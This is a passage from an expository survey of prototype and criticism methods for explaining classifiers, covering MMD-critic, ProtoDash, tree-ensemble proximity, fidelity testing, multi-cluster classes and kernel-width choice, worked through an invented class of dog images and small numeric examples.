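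The cat still becomes the fourth criticism because of the diversity term. Once the search has one criticism from each group, adding another dog would lower the total by at least 0.8, whereas adding the cat raises it by 0.01 because it resembles nothing else. This may explain why Kim and colleagues report that the criticisms of their handwritten digits "clearly capture outliers", even though Lloyd and Ghahramani found that the witness function passes over outliers. With many prototypes, the two distributions match closely and the witness values are small nearly everywhere, so the diversity term determines most of the picks, and it favours isolated cases. Kim and colleagues didn't publish a run without the term, so this explanation remains a guess.

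The number of features also matters. Lloyd and Ghahramani warn that density estimates become unreliable in high-dimensional data and can make the witness function uninterpretable, so they reduced each case to two numbers before applying the function to ten-dimensional data and to digits. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) repeats the warning. MMD-critic, however, used the raw pixels and the full embeddings. If the kernel is narrow compared with the typical distance between pictures in such a space, nearly every picture is similar only to itself. Every picture that isn't a prototype then scores about 1/n, and the order of the criticisms is practically arbitrary.

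A better kernel would improve the choice of criticisms. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) proposes learning the kernel that makes the difference between two sets easiest to detect, including how much weight each feature gets. The resulting test was more powerful than one with a standard Gaussian kernel, which suggests that the extremes of the learned kernel's witness function also show more clearly where the sets differ. However, if a summary used the learned kernel to choose its criticisms but not its prototypes, the two would rest on different measures of similarity, and readers would need to know that.

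### Distance, weights and graphs

The simplest alternative is to show the cases farthest from their nearest prototype. In the invented class, the costumed dogs and the mislabelled cat are all at distance 1, while every other dog is at 0.2, so the rule ranks them equally and doesn't distinguish a small group from a single error. The first five criticisms could also all be costumed dogs, unless each new pick takes into account its distance from the criticisms already chosen.

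ProtoDash's criticisms are its "lowest weighted prototypes", and Gurumoorthy and colleagues present it as an advantage that one procedure yields both prototypes and criticisms. On the invented class, this works with six prototypes, because the costumed dog has the lowest weight. It fails with five, because the four outdoor dogs split their group's weight and each ends up with less than the single indoor dog. The criticism would then be an outdoor dog, the most common kind of picture in the class. A low weight can mean that a picture is rare or that it closely resembles several other prototypes.

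The result isn't a criticism in MMD-critic's sense either, because a criticism is a case that the selected prototypes miss, and this case is one of the prototypes. MMD-critic presents a costumed dog as a criticism when its eight prototypes under-represent such dogs, whereas ProtoDash adds one as its sixth prototype when its first five under-represent them.

*MARGIN* (2017), by Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, uses a graph in which each case is a node linked to similar cases. Each node gets a value that depends on the question being asked, and the method looks for nodes whose value differs sharply from their neighbours'. If the value were the label, the method would find pictures labelled differently from those around them, which are probably borderline or mislabelled. In the invented class, the members of a group are interchangeable and linked only to one another, so every node has the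 same value as its neighbours. The method would therefore miss the costumed dogs, even though they are a small group atypical of their class.

How much the choice among these notions matters depends on how often they disagree on real data. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) used trained models to score the images in four standard collections in five ways, one of which was the model's confidence. The five scores correlated strongly, which suggests that confusing one notion with another often does little harm, at least among notions that rely on a model. But a correlation over a whole collection mostly reflects the many ordinary images, while criticisms come from the few unusual ones. Carlini and colleagues also found that combining the scores helped separate uncommon kinds of image from images that the model had merely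 memorized. A summary of the dogs would likewise have to separate the costumed dogs from the cat.

### Is this outlier detection?

One referee of Kim and colleagues' paper objected that the part of MMD-critic that picks criticisms "seems to be of an outlier selection algorithm". Because the paper compared the method only with ways of choosing prototypes, the referee said its baselines could be considered straw men. A second referee said that people might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms.

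The objection is only partly right about how the method works. An outlier detector ranks cases by how isolated they are from the data, so the choice of prototypes doesn't affect its ranking. In the invented class, it would put the costumed dogs first, whether or not the summary already included one. MMD-critic's ranking depends on the prototypes, and with only two of them it begins with an indoor and an outdoor dog, which no outlier detector would rank first. The witness function also responds to groups of cases, and the cat is selected only because of the diversity term.

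None of this shows that MMD-critic's criticisms are more useful. Someone who has seen one outdoor and one indoor dog would learn more from a costumed dog than from another indoor one, so an outlier detector would have made the better first pick. The complaint about missing baselines is therefore still valid, and Kim and colleagues more or less accept it. Their slides list several kinds of outlier detection as related work, including distance-based and clustering-based methods, and name "human experiments to compare with outlier methods" as future work. A fair comparison would keep the prototypes fixed and take the criticisms from MMD-critic, an outlier detector and a random draw. The pilot study with people did not test criticisms from the last two.

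## Whether the examples describe the data or the model

Suppose two classifiers train on the same photographs of dogs, including the invented class of 100 images, now taken to be spaniels. One learns to recognize spaniels by their ears. It labels the outdoor and indoor dogs correctly but misses the five in costume, whose hoods cover their ears. The other learns to recognize spaniels by the lawns they stand on. It labels the 70 outdoor dogs correctly, misses the other 30, and mislabels 30 setters on lawns as spaniels. Running MMD-critic on the pixels of the 100 images labelled "spaniel" in the training data gives the same prototypes and criticisms for both classifiers, because the algorithm uses nothing that depends on either. The selected examples may therefore summarize the labelled class well without describing either model.

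Vidal and Ferry introduce prototypes as a way to justify a classifier's decision ("you were classified like these cases"), but the classifier doesn't appear in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) they then describe.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses a test much like this thought experiment. The test ranks the training cases by similarity to a new case, once with a trained model and once with a copy whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the similarity measure ignores the model. When similarity is computed on raw inputs such as pixels, the rankings are always identical. The test was meant for explanations of single decisions, but prototype methods use the same kinds of similarity, so the result also applies to them unless the model affects the summary in some other way, such as through the choice of cases,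 the choice of features or the selection score.

### Which cases belong to the class

The simplest change is to group the images by predicted label instead of true label. The ear classifier's learned class has 95 images, 70 outdoors and 25 indoors, so no method can select a costumed dog from it. The lawn classifier's learned class has 100 images, 70 spaniels and 30 setters. If the setters resemble one another as much as the members of a group do, and don't resemble the spaniels at all, MMD-critic picks a setter as its second prototype. Someone who sees a setter among the prototypes for "spaniel" can tell that the model misclassifies some setters, and the lawn in the picture suggests why.

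This needs only the model's predictions, but it reflects the model only through the model's mistakes. If both classifiers had labelled every dog correctly, their learned classes would have the same members, and a summary based on pixels would again be the same for both, although one classifier relies on ears and the other on lawns. That can easily happen with training images, because a large network often labels nearly all of them correctly. Images the model hasn't trained on are therefore better for this purpose.

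### Which features to compare

An embedding from a different network fails the randomization test, as pixels do, because it doesn't change when the model under study changes. Kim and colleagues chose their dog photographs using a ready-made network's embedding, so their prototypes reflect which dogs that network represents similarly. Such prototypes summarize a collection well, but they are weak evidence about any other classifier.

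An embedding taken from the studied model depends on that model, but some versions don't depend on it enough. Hanawa and colleagues tested several similarity measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. Besides the randomization test, they checked whether the training case most similar to a new case belonged to the class the model predicted for the new case. For a harder check, they randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a model on those, and checked whether the most similar training case came from the same original class as the new case. The table shows the average success rates for four of the measures.

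| Similarity | Passes the randomization test | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Distance in all hidden layers together | No | 85% | 69% |
| Cosine between gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Using all the layers failed because, on two collections, the rankings from the trained and random models still had a correlation above 0.7. This is probably because a network's early layers pass on much of the input even when their parameters are random. Rankings from the last layer depended on the model but were no better than rankings from raw inputs at finding cases of the same original class. The last layer seems to keep what matters for the label and lose some of what distinguishes different kinds of cases with the same label.

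The gradient of a case records how each of the model's parameters would have to change to fit that case better. Under the last measure in the table, two cases are alike if they would push the parameters in the same direction. For a simple linear classifier, this similarity is the cosine between the model's errors on the two cases multiplied by the cosine between the inputs. The cosine between the errors is never negative when the two cases have the same label, so part of the 99.6 per cent comes from using the label in the calculation. The 75 per cent is more impressive, because the errors alone did no better than chance at finding the original class. The measure gives 1 for a case with itself, so it could also serve as a kernel for MMD-critic, although Hanawa and colleagues tested it only for finding the nearest training case.

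Prototypes chosen in the classifier's own embedding can still mislead readers about what the model uses. Suppose a network represents each dog by two numbers, one for its ears and one for the lawn, and calculates the spaniel score from the ears alone. Two dogs with the same ear number get the same score, even if their lawn numbers are 0 and 3. But a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 gives them a similarity of about 0.0001, so the summary will include separate prototypes for dogs on and off the lawn, and a reader may conclude that the lawn matters to the model. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) object on similar grounds that MMD-critic uses the classifier "only indirectly", even when it runs on a network's hidden representation.

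One could instead compare cases by how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Poché and colleagues describe a method that computes a map of these contributions for every training case and searches for similar maps. In the example above, the lawn would then not affect the comparison. But they add that researchers have questioned whether these maps capture what happens inside a network, so this measure of similarity may also be doubtful.

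### Shared leaves in tree ensembles

For some models, a good measure of similarity follows almost directly from how they compute their answers. A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 50, until the case reaches an end point called a leaf, which determines the answer. A random forest averages the answers of many trees. In *Tree Space Prototypes*, Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016) measured the similarity of two cases by the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf, an existing measure called proximity. If two dogs reach the same leaf in 80 of 100 trees, their proximity is 0.8 and their distance is 0.2, the values within a group of the invented class.

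The forest's prediction for a new case is a weighted average of training labels, and only training cases that share at least one leaf with the new case have any weight. Two cases with proximity 1 therefore always get the same prediction. But two patients can get the same diagnosis through entirely different leaves. Proximity thus captures how the forest reached its predictions as well as what they were. In the published version of their paper, Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020) argue that a distance should capture both, and that ordinary distance between features captures neither.

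The 2020 paper extends the measure to boosted trees, where each new tree improves on the sum of the earlier ones. Some trees change the final prediction much more than others, so the measure weights each tree in proportion to γ² × V, where γ is the tree's step size and V is the variance of its predictions.

Contrary to the paper's claim, the forest distance as defined there always satisfies the triangle inequality. If two cases reach different leaves in a tree, no third case can share a leaf with both. The distance between two cases in any tree is therefore never greater than the sum of their distances to a third, and the same is true of the average over all trees. The guarantee for the k-medoids swap algorithm, which depends on this inequality, therefore holds for forest distance too.

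Tan and colleagues choose prototypes with the k-medoids objective, but match each case only with prototypes of its own class. Their greedy algorithm works on all the classes at once and adds each new prototype wherever it lowers the total distance most, so a varied class tends to get more prototypes than a uniform one. The search starts from an imaginary prototype at distance 1 from everything and is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the largest possible reduction from that starting total. Unlike MMD-critic's guarantee, this one doesn't require the images to be almost unrelated. On the invented class, the total starts at 100, and the guarantee is that three prototypes will lower it to at most 49. The search actually lowers it to 19.4, which is the best possible total.

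Tan and colleagues compared the two distances on handwritten 4s and 9s. With forest distance, the main prototypes included a 4 with a closed top and a 9 with a hooked tail, which ordinary distance missed. The comparison covers one pair of digits and was judged by eye, but one would expect these shapes to matter in a model that tells 4s from 9s.

### Confidence and adversarial steps

Many classifiers, including neural networks, give a probability with each label, which can be used to rank the cases. Stock and Cisse's simplest rule takes images with a confidence above 0.9 as prototypes and those with a confidence below 0.1 as criticisms. The rule doesn't account for variety, so if a model gives all 70 images of outdoor dogs a confidence above 0.9, they all qualify as prototypes and the rule offers no way to choose among them.

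Their main method measures how easily the classifier's answer changes. It uses adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. The method follows these steps for each image.

1. Calculate, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the classifier's error.
2. Change every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction.
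3. Check whether the classifier still gives the correct label.
4. Repeat, up to ten times.

Images that keep their label through all ten steps are candidate prototypes, and images whose label changes after one step are candidate criticisms. Of the four kinds of atypical case, these criticisms are borderline cases. Stock and Cisse found that people matched new images to classes better with this method than with MMD-critic, and they also used the method to look for racial bias in what a network had learned about basketball.

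The step count is closely related to confidence. If a classifier has two classes and a linear score w·x + b, each step lowers the score by the same amount, the step size times the sum of the absolute weights. The number of steps is therefore proportional to the score, apart from rounding. Confidence also rises with the score, so both measures rank the images in the same order. They can differ only because a neural network isn't linear, so an image with high confidence may lie close to a boundary in some direction.

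Stock and Cisse call the survivors "very representative" of what the classifier has learned about the class. I would be more careful with that word, because surviving shows only that an image is far from the boundary, and in the linear case the farthest images are the most extreme. A spaniel with enormous ears might survive more steps than an ordinary one. Survivors may also be rare. In a related experiment in the same paper, ten steps of size 0.001 reduced a network's accuracy from 77 to 8 per cent, so only about one in ten of the correctly labelled images survived. The method depends on the model but ignores how common each kind of image is, which is what MMD-critic measures.

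### Fidelity

With so many ways to bring in the model, one needs a test of whether the result agrees with it. The usual test lets a nearest-prototype classifier stand in for the model and measures its fidelity, the share of cases on which the two agree. It works like this:

1. Run the model on a set of cases and record its labels.
2. Choose prototypes for every class, and give each one the label the model gave it.
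3. Classify new cases with these prototypes.
4. Count how often the resulting labels match the model's own.

Fidelity can't be measured for the prototypes of one class alone, since with only spaniel prototypes every picture would be classified as a spaniel. It depends on the prototypes of all the classes and on the distance used to find the nearest one. It also needs a baseline, because if a model labels nine patients in ten as healthy, a stand-in that always answers "healthy" has a fidelity of 90 per cent.

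*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* describes fidelity as a comparison between the model and its stand-in on the cases used to train the stand-in. New cases are a stricter test, because each prototype is its own nearest prototype, so the stand-in always agrees with the model on it.

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares the labels with the truth. The 2016 version of *Tree Space Prototypes* reported only accuracy. On 214 samples of glass of six types, its prototypes were right between 35 and 47 per cent of the time, while ordinary k-medoids was right 56 per cent of the time. Without the forest's own predictions, readers can't tell whether the prototypes described the forest badly or the forest classified glass badly. The 2020 version reports that prototypes sometimes classify better than the forest they came from, which makes them better classifiers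 but imperfect explanations of the forest. If a forest is right 90 per cent of the time and its prototypes 93 per cent, the two must disagree on at least 3 per cent of cases.

### Alike Parts

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, measure fidelity directly, on held-out cases from six tables of data with 7 to 31 features each, on subjects such as diabetes, wine and airline passengers. The model is a random forest, and the distance is based on shared leaves. They add a term to the k-medoids objective, which becomes

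Σᵢ min_{p ∈ P} [d(xᵢ, p) + β × s(xᵢ, p)].

Here P is the set of prototypes, and s is the importance that a case and a prototype share. To calculate s, one estimates how much each feature contributed to the forest's predictions for the case and for the prototype, multiplies the two contributions for each feature, and adds up the products. The paper also tries two alternatives to multiplication. The constant β sets how much s counts.

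The algorithm minimizes the total, so a positive β penalizes shared importance. Suppose the prediction for a patient depends only on glucose. The prediction for one prototype, at distance 0.3, also depends only on glucose, and the prediction for another, at distance 0.4, depends only on age. With β = 0.5, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for the glucose prototype and 0.4 for the age prototype, so the algorithm matches the patient with the age prototype. Karolczak and Stefanowski want prototypes that depend on a wider range of features, and they report that the features highlighted across the wine and diabetes prototypes became more varied. But the formula doesn't compare prototypes with one another. It increases variety by matching cases with prototypes that the forest classified using other features, which is odd in a method meant to show people what a case and its prototype have in common.

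The table gives the fidelity for the version that selects the same number of prototypes in each class. The importance estimates in the two columns on the right come from different programs, Tree SHAP and Tree Interpreter. The simple models are naive Bayes, logistic regression and a single decision tree, trained to imitate the forest, and the table shows the best of the three.

| Data | Best simple model | Prototypes, distance only | With Tree SHAP | With Tree Interpreter |
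|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 83.3% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Rain in Australia | 93.2% | 95.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Breast cancer | 94.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes | 89.0% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Passenger satisfaction | 91.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Wine quality | 70.5% | 79.8% | 86.7% | 82.9% |

The prototypes imitated the forest better than the simple models did on all six collections, even without the new term. The evidence for the term itself is weaker. Across the paper's three selection algorithms, it raised fidelity in 15 comparisons, lowered it in 15 and left it unchanged in 6. Karolczak and Stefanowski report a positive trend with a p-value of about 0.068. A one-sided test for improvement gives roughly that value when it compares the better of the two importance estimates with the original each time.

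They also chose the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test cases, so all the figures for prototypes are somewhat optimistic. That choice favours the new objective, which has more settings to adjust. Their more modest conclusion, that variety in the features needn't reduce fidelity, fits the numbers better, though fidelity fell from 78.7 to 61.1 per cent in one case.

### The resemblance a person sees

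High fidelity shows that the prototypes and the distance together reproduce the model's labels, but not that the model relies on the similarities a person notices between cases. At the extreme, the distance between two cases could be 0 if the model gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. One case drawn at random from each learned class would then give 100 per cent fidelity, but a person who looked at those cases would learn almost nothing about the model.

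Forest distance is far more informative than that, but it has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Finding the nearest prototype requires running the whole forest to see which leaves the cases reach, so the fidelity score depends partly on the forest and not only on the prototypes. A person looking at the prototypes can't see the leaves and has to judge similarity by eye.

In a collection where every spaniel stands on a lawn and no other dog does, the ear classifier and the lawn classifier give the same labels, so the same prototypes have the same fidelity to both. Most people would look at the dogs in the prototypes and assume that the model's labels depend on the dogs, which is wrong for the lawn classifier. Only a picture of a spaniel off a lawn, or of another dog on one, would distinguish the two models, and the collection contains neither.

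One reply is to build the prototypes into the model. *This Looks Like That* (2018) argues that explanations from prototypes that play no part in a model's computation "are not always faithful" to its decisions. It introduces ProtoPNet, a network that compares patches of a new image with prototypes, which are patches of training images, and calculates the label from the similarities. For one of its bird prototypes, the nearest patches in the collection were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another they were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

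A person may not recognize the similarity that ProtoPNet finds between an image and a prototype, because the network compares embeddings. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that specially designed noise, or the traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image, can distort these comparisons. So even a prototype that the model really uses may match a new image for reasons that nobody can see in the two pictures.

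Another reply is to find out what drives the similarity. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) changes one characteristic of an image at a time, such as hue or shape, and measures how much the similarity to a prototype drops. In one of its examples, hue mattered more than shape, and the paper supports this with images of other classes that the network scored as highly similar to the prototype.

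Karolczak and Stefanowski respond by highlighting the shared features. They multiply each feature's importance for the case by its importance for the nearest prototype, then mark the features whose product is above average, or a fixed number with the highest products. For one diabetes patient, the prototype found with the original objective shared only glucose, while the one found with the new objective also shared age and a family history score. This works for tables, where each feature has a name, and it shows a reader which columns to compare.

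The marked features are similar in importance, though not necessarily in value. In both of the paper's diabetes examples, the patient and the new prototype differ in age by ten years or more. One setting also ignores whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, so it could mark glucose as shared even when a high level counted towards diabetes in one case and a low level counted against it in the other. Karolczak and Stefanowski haven't yet tested whether the highlighting helps people understand the model, and they call this the most important next step.

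## Classes made of several clusters

A summary can easily miss part of a class that contains several kinds of case, even when its similarity measure comes from the model. Several clusters aren't a problem if each one has a prototype and the reader knows how many cases that prototype represents. The summary misleads if a prototype lies between clusters, if a cluster has no prototype, if the reader assumes that prototypes shown the same way represent groups of the same size, or if the clusters result from the user's settings rather than the class.

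### A prototype between clusters

Suppose a class has seven cases, each described by one number: 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10. If k-medoids selects one prototype, it chooses 5 because the distances from 5 to the other cases have the smallest total, 24. The next smallest is 27, for 2 and 8. But 5 is the only case without a close neighbour. If the low numbers represented pictures of dogs outdoors and the high numbers pictures of dogs indoors, 5 might be a dog standing in a doorway, and someone who saw only that picture would have a poor idea of either group.

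With two prototypes the problem disappears. The best pairs, such as 1 and 9, have a total distance of 8, and none includes 5. The swap algorithm PAM starts with 5 but still finds one of these pairs, because it can later replace 5 with a better case. MMD-critic never drops a prototype, so a bad first pick stays in the summary no matter how many prototypes are added.

MMD-critic's first prototype is the case with the highest average similarity to the class, so whether it starts with 5 depends on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the averages are as follows.

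| γ | Average for 1 or 9 | Average for 2 or 8 | Average for 5 | First prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (narrow) | 0.248 | 0.198 | 0.143 | 1 or 9 |
| 0.07 | 0.463 | 0.478 | 0.438 | 2 or 8 |
| 0.01 (wide) | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.870 | 5 |

With the narrow kernel, only close neighbours contribute to a case's score, so the case at the centre of a cluster scores highest. With the wide kernel, all seven cases contribute, and the middle one scores highest because it is never very far from any of the others.

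This failure can't occur in the invented class of 100 images, because none of them resembles two groups. In a real collection the failure is hard to notice, because a dog in a doorway looks like an ordinary picture.

### A cluster without a prototype

A short summary of the invented class can miss its cluster of five costumed dogs. The table shows when each method first selects one of them. A stands for the 70 outdoor dogs, B for the 25 indoor dogs and C for the costumed dogs.

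| Method | First three prototypes | First costumed dog | What the summary tells about group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | A, B, C | pick 3 | nothing, unless someone adds counts |
| Set cover | A, B, C | pick 3 | the number of images each prototype newly covers |
| Optimal transport | A, B, C | pick 3 | weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 |
| ProtoDash | A, B, A | pick 6 | weights, which the reader must add up by group |
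| MMD-critic | A, B, A | pick 9 | the number of prototypes from each group |
| ProtoGreedy | A, B, A | pick 10 | weights, as for ProtoDash |
| Random draw | varies | pick 17 on average | roughly, the number of images from each group |

K-medoids, set cover and optimal transport come first because they are designed to keep every image close to a prototype, while the other methods are designed to reproduce the make-up of the class.

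This order doesn't show which methods are better, though. K-medoids and optimal transport pick a costumed dog early because group A is uniform. If A consisted of two slightly different halves, neither method would choose a costumed dog as its third pick.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, found a cluster of cats sitting in cartons among the training images labelled "carton" in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A network trained on these images had learned to use features of the cats as evidence for "carton". With few prototypes, the cat images showed up only as a group of outliers, and they got a prototype of their own once the researchers increased the number. A summary with fewer prototypes would therefore have hidden both the cluster and the flaw in the model.

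Criticisms are meant to reveal such omissions, but if there are few prototypes, the criticisms that do so are selected late. With one outdoor and one indoor prototype, MMD-critic's first two criticisms are another indoor dog and another outdoor dog.

### Equal pictures for unequal groups

The three images that k-medoids selects from the invented class look equally important on the page, although they represent 70, 25 and 5 images. MMD-critic selects more prototypes from common kinds of image, but if it selects nine in total, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the class gets either no prototypes or at least one, which is 11 per cent of them.

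Dreyer and colleagues print beside each prototype the number of training images closest to it and its similarity to the class average. Their eight prototypes for polar bears include bears on ice, bears in water and bears against a grey background, and the counts let a reader see which of these are common.

However, a prototype's count is the number of cases nearest to it, which can differ from the number that resemble it. In the example with seven numbers, if the prototypes are 1 and 9, the case 5 is at distance 4 from both. A program has to assign it to one of them, so it reports groups of four and three, and which group is larger is arbitrary. A picture of a cat mislabelled as a dog would likewise add 1 to the count of some dog prototype. Reporting the distance to the farthest member next to the count helps, because a group with a very distant member probably contains cases of another kind.

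A cluster can also be large because the clustering failed. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, divided each of 90 image classes into ten clusters and displayed only the largest. They note that this cluster may contain the most typical images, or a mix of leftover images that the algorithm couldn't divide further.

### Several kinds of image behind one label

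Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know what the output neuron for a class responds to. This is the unit of a network whose value rises with the evidence for that class. The neuron for "grocery store" has to respond to rows of fruit and also to a shopfront seen from the car park. Earlier researchers had used optimization to construct an image that makes such a neuron respond as strongly as possible. They often got a jumble of colours and parts from different kinds of picture, which is an artificial counterpart of the dog in the doorway. Nguyen and colleagues separated the kinds first:

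1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and record the 4,096 numbers by which the network represents each one shortly before its output.
2. Reduce the 4,096 numbers to 50, and then use t-SNE, a program that draws such data as a flat map on which similar cases should lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and adjust the pixels of this average until the neuron responds strongly.

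The result is ten pictures per class. For "movie theater", some show rows of seats and others show the facade by day or by night. The "bow tie" pictures show ties on a white background, on people and on cats. When the researchers started from a blend of two images from different clusters, the adjustment usually moved it into one of the two clusters and rarely produced a mixture. This suggests that the network recognizes distinct kinds of image under one label, so a single prototype could not describe what it has learned.

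One cluster of bell peppers consisted of stuffed peppers, but the picture constructed from it did not show a proper stuffed pepper. The neuron may not respond to the stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common that the adjustment drifts towards them. A prototype for stuffed peppers would be a fair summary of the labelled class, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that the network has learned something about stuffing.

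Text classifiers seem to behave similarly. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) examines a model that sorts prompts into benign and malicious ones. The paper scores each prompt by the balance of the model's internal evidence. The scores of correctly recognized benign prompts have three peaks, and k-means with three clusters separates long structured prompts, medium-length instructions and very short tasks such as translation. The paper concludes that the model reaches the benign label in several ways. The three peaks are better evidence for this than the three clusters, because the number of clusters in k-means is chosen in advance. Since prompt length differs between the clusters, the score may also partly reflect length.

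### One meaning in each data set

A summary can also look more uniform than what it describes if all its examples come from the same part of the data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model, picked neurons at random, and read the ten sentences from each collection that activated each neuron most.

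The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by source. Those from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and reported events, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling documents or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each set alone would have convinced most readers that they knew what the neuron does.

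To check that they weren't imagining the patterns, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen.

| Sets of ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Distinct sets judged |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 25 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 33 |
| Sentences drawn at random | 14% | 29 |

A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to mean anything, but its top sentences looked as coherent as a real neuron's. The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

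They explain this by the geometry of the embeddings. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region, and within a region, neighbouring sentences are alike. The ten sentences farthest in any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, whatever the direction means. The different patterns also can't always be ranked by strength, because the neuron's top activations overlapped in 38 per cent of comparisons between two collections.

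Bolukbasi and colleagues studied sentences that produced extreme values in a network's neurons, whereas prototypes are typical examples of a class, but the warning still applies. If all the available spaniel photographs come from one breeder's website, the prototypes may closely resemble one another but give little evidence of how the model treats other spaniels.

More recently, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature of a language model several descriptions instead of one. The descriptions for one feature of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles such as "a" before certain nouns. The paper reports that individual features often cover very diverse concepts.

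### Clusters that come from the settings

Finding clusters in a class is easier than showing that the class really has them. For seven evenly spaced cases, from 0 to 6, the total distance to the nearest medoid is 12 with one medoid and 6 with two. The total halves even though the data have no gap, so a halved total is not strong evidence of two clusters. In the earlier example, which does have two clusters, the total falls from 24 to 8. Adding a second medoid always lowers the total, so the useful evidence is how much more it falls than it would for evenly spaced cases.

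Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *PURE* when they split neurons in image networks. Some of these neurons respond to unrelated things, such as lipstick and boars. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, described each image by how much the neurons in the layer below had contributed, and divided the images into two clusters with k-means. Because they always used two clusters, they also split neurons that respond to only one thing. To tell the cases apart, they compared the average distance between images in different clusters with the average distance within clusters. A large gap indicates that the neuron responds to different things.

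The average distance between clusters has to be much larger than the average distance within them, since some gap appears even without real clusters. When the seven evenly spaced cases are split into 0 to 2 and 3 to 6, the average distance is 3.5 between the clusters and 1.6 within them. Dreyer and colleagues also measured distance with another network's embeddings as a substitute for human judgement, and say that tests with people should follow.

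The embedding can also create clusters. One neuron in the same work responded to vegetation on the horizon. When the researchers compared its images by all the activations in the layer, some were far apart because one showed an aeroplane and another a boat. Clustering on those distances could separate pictures with planes from pictures with boats, although that difference plays no part in what the neuron does. Comparing the images by contributions from the layer below largely removed this effect, because those contributions include only what the neuron used.

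*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) compares the activations of several image networks with what it calls decision patterns, on four collections including ImageNet. With decision patterns, each class forms one compact cluster, and the average cosine similarity within a class typically exceeds 0.9. With activations, the same classes are much more dispersed and often overlap. So whether bell peppers form one cluster or ten depends on the representation. A summary of decision patterns might need only one prototype per class, but that prototype would not show that the bell pepper class includes both red peppers on a plate and green ones on the plant.

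A two-dimensional map adds another source of error. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) constructs data in which all the distances are nearly equal and shows that t-SNE can still draw two clear clusters. It also gives an example in which t-SNE draws a shapeless blob from data that, apart from one deliberately placed point, divide easily into two clusters. Nguyen and colleagues ran k-means on a t-SNE map, so some of their ten clusters may be products of the map. Their pictures of theatres from inside and outside are evidence that many are not, but a boundary between two similar groups of peppers is less trustworthy. They also chose the number of clusters by hand and call the true number of kinds an important open question.

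### Choosing the kernel width

Under a very narrow kernel, no image resembles any other, so each image is its own cluster and all selections of the same size are equally good. Under a very wide kernel, all images resemble each other, so all selections score nearly the same.

1. For small γ, the kernel exp(−γd²) is approximately 1 − γd², where d is the distance between two cases.
2. MMD² adds two average similarities and subtracts twice a third, so the 1s cancel (1 + 1 − 2 = 0).
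3. The squared distances that are left combine to give

MMD² ≈ 2γ × ‖average of the class − average of the prototypes‖².

A very wide kernel thus compares only the averages of the data and the prototypes. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10 average 5, so the single prototype 5 matches them almost perfectly, as does the pair 0 and 10. With γ = 0.01, ProtoDash selects 5, then 0 and 10. This summary shows the middle and the extremes but no typical member of either cluster. ProtoDash partly corrects this by lowering the weight of 5 from 0.87 to 0.40 as it adds the other two.

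A common rule of thumb sets the width to the median distance between pairs of cases. Here the median is 5, which gives γ = 0.02, and the first prototype is again the case between the clusters. The rule fails because many pairs have one case from each cluster, so the median reflects the gap between clusters more than the spread within them.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose the width by cross-validation instead. That is an improvement if the validation task depends on the clusters the reader cares about, but a kernel may predict labels well without capturing distinctions that don't affect the labels. The guarantee for MMD-critic's greedy search isn't useful for choosing the width either, because it holds only for extremely narrow kernels. In his slides on the method, Jitkrittum asks what happens if the collection is very large. Going from 100 images to 10,000 doubles the γ required for the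 guarantee, even if the closest two images stay equally far apart. In practice they will be closer, which raises the required γ further.

The safest course is to try several widths and look at the prototypes each time. With the seven numbers, a reader who saw 1, then 2, then 5 would know that the choice of prototype depends on the width, which a single run would not show.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

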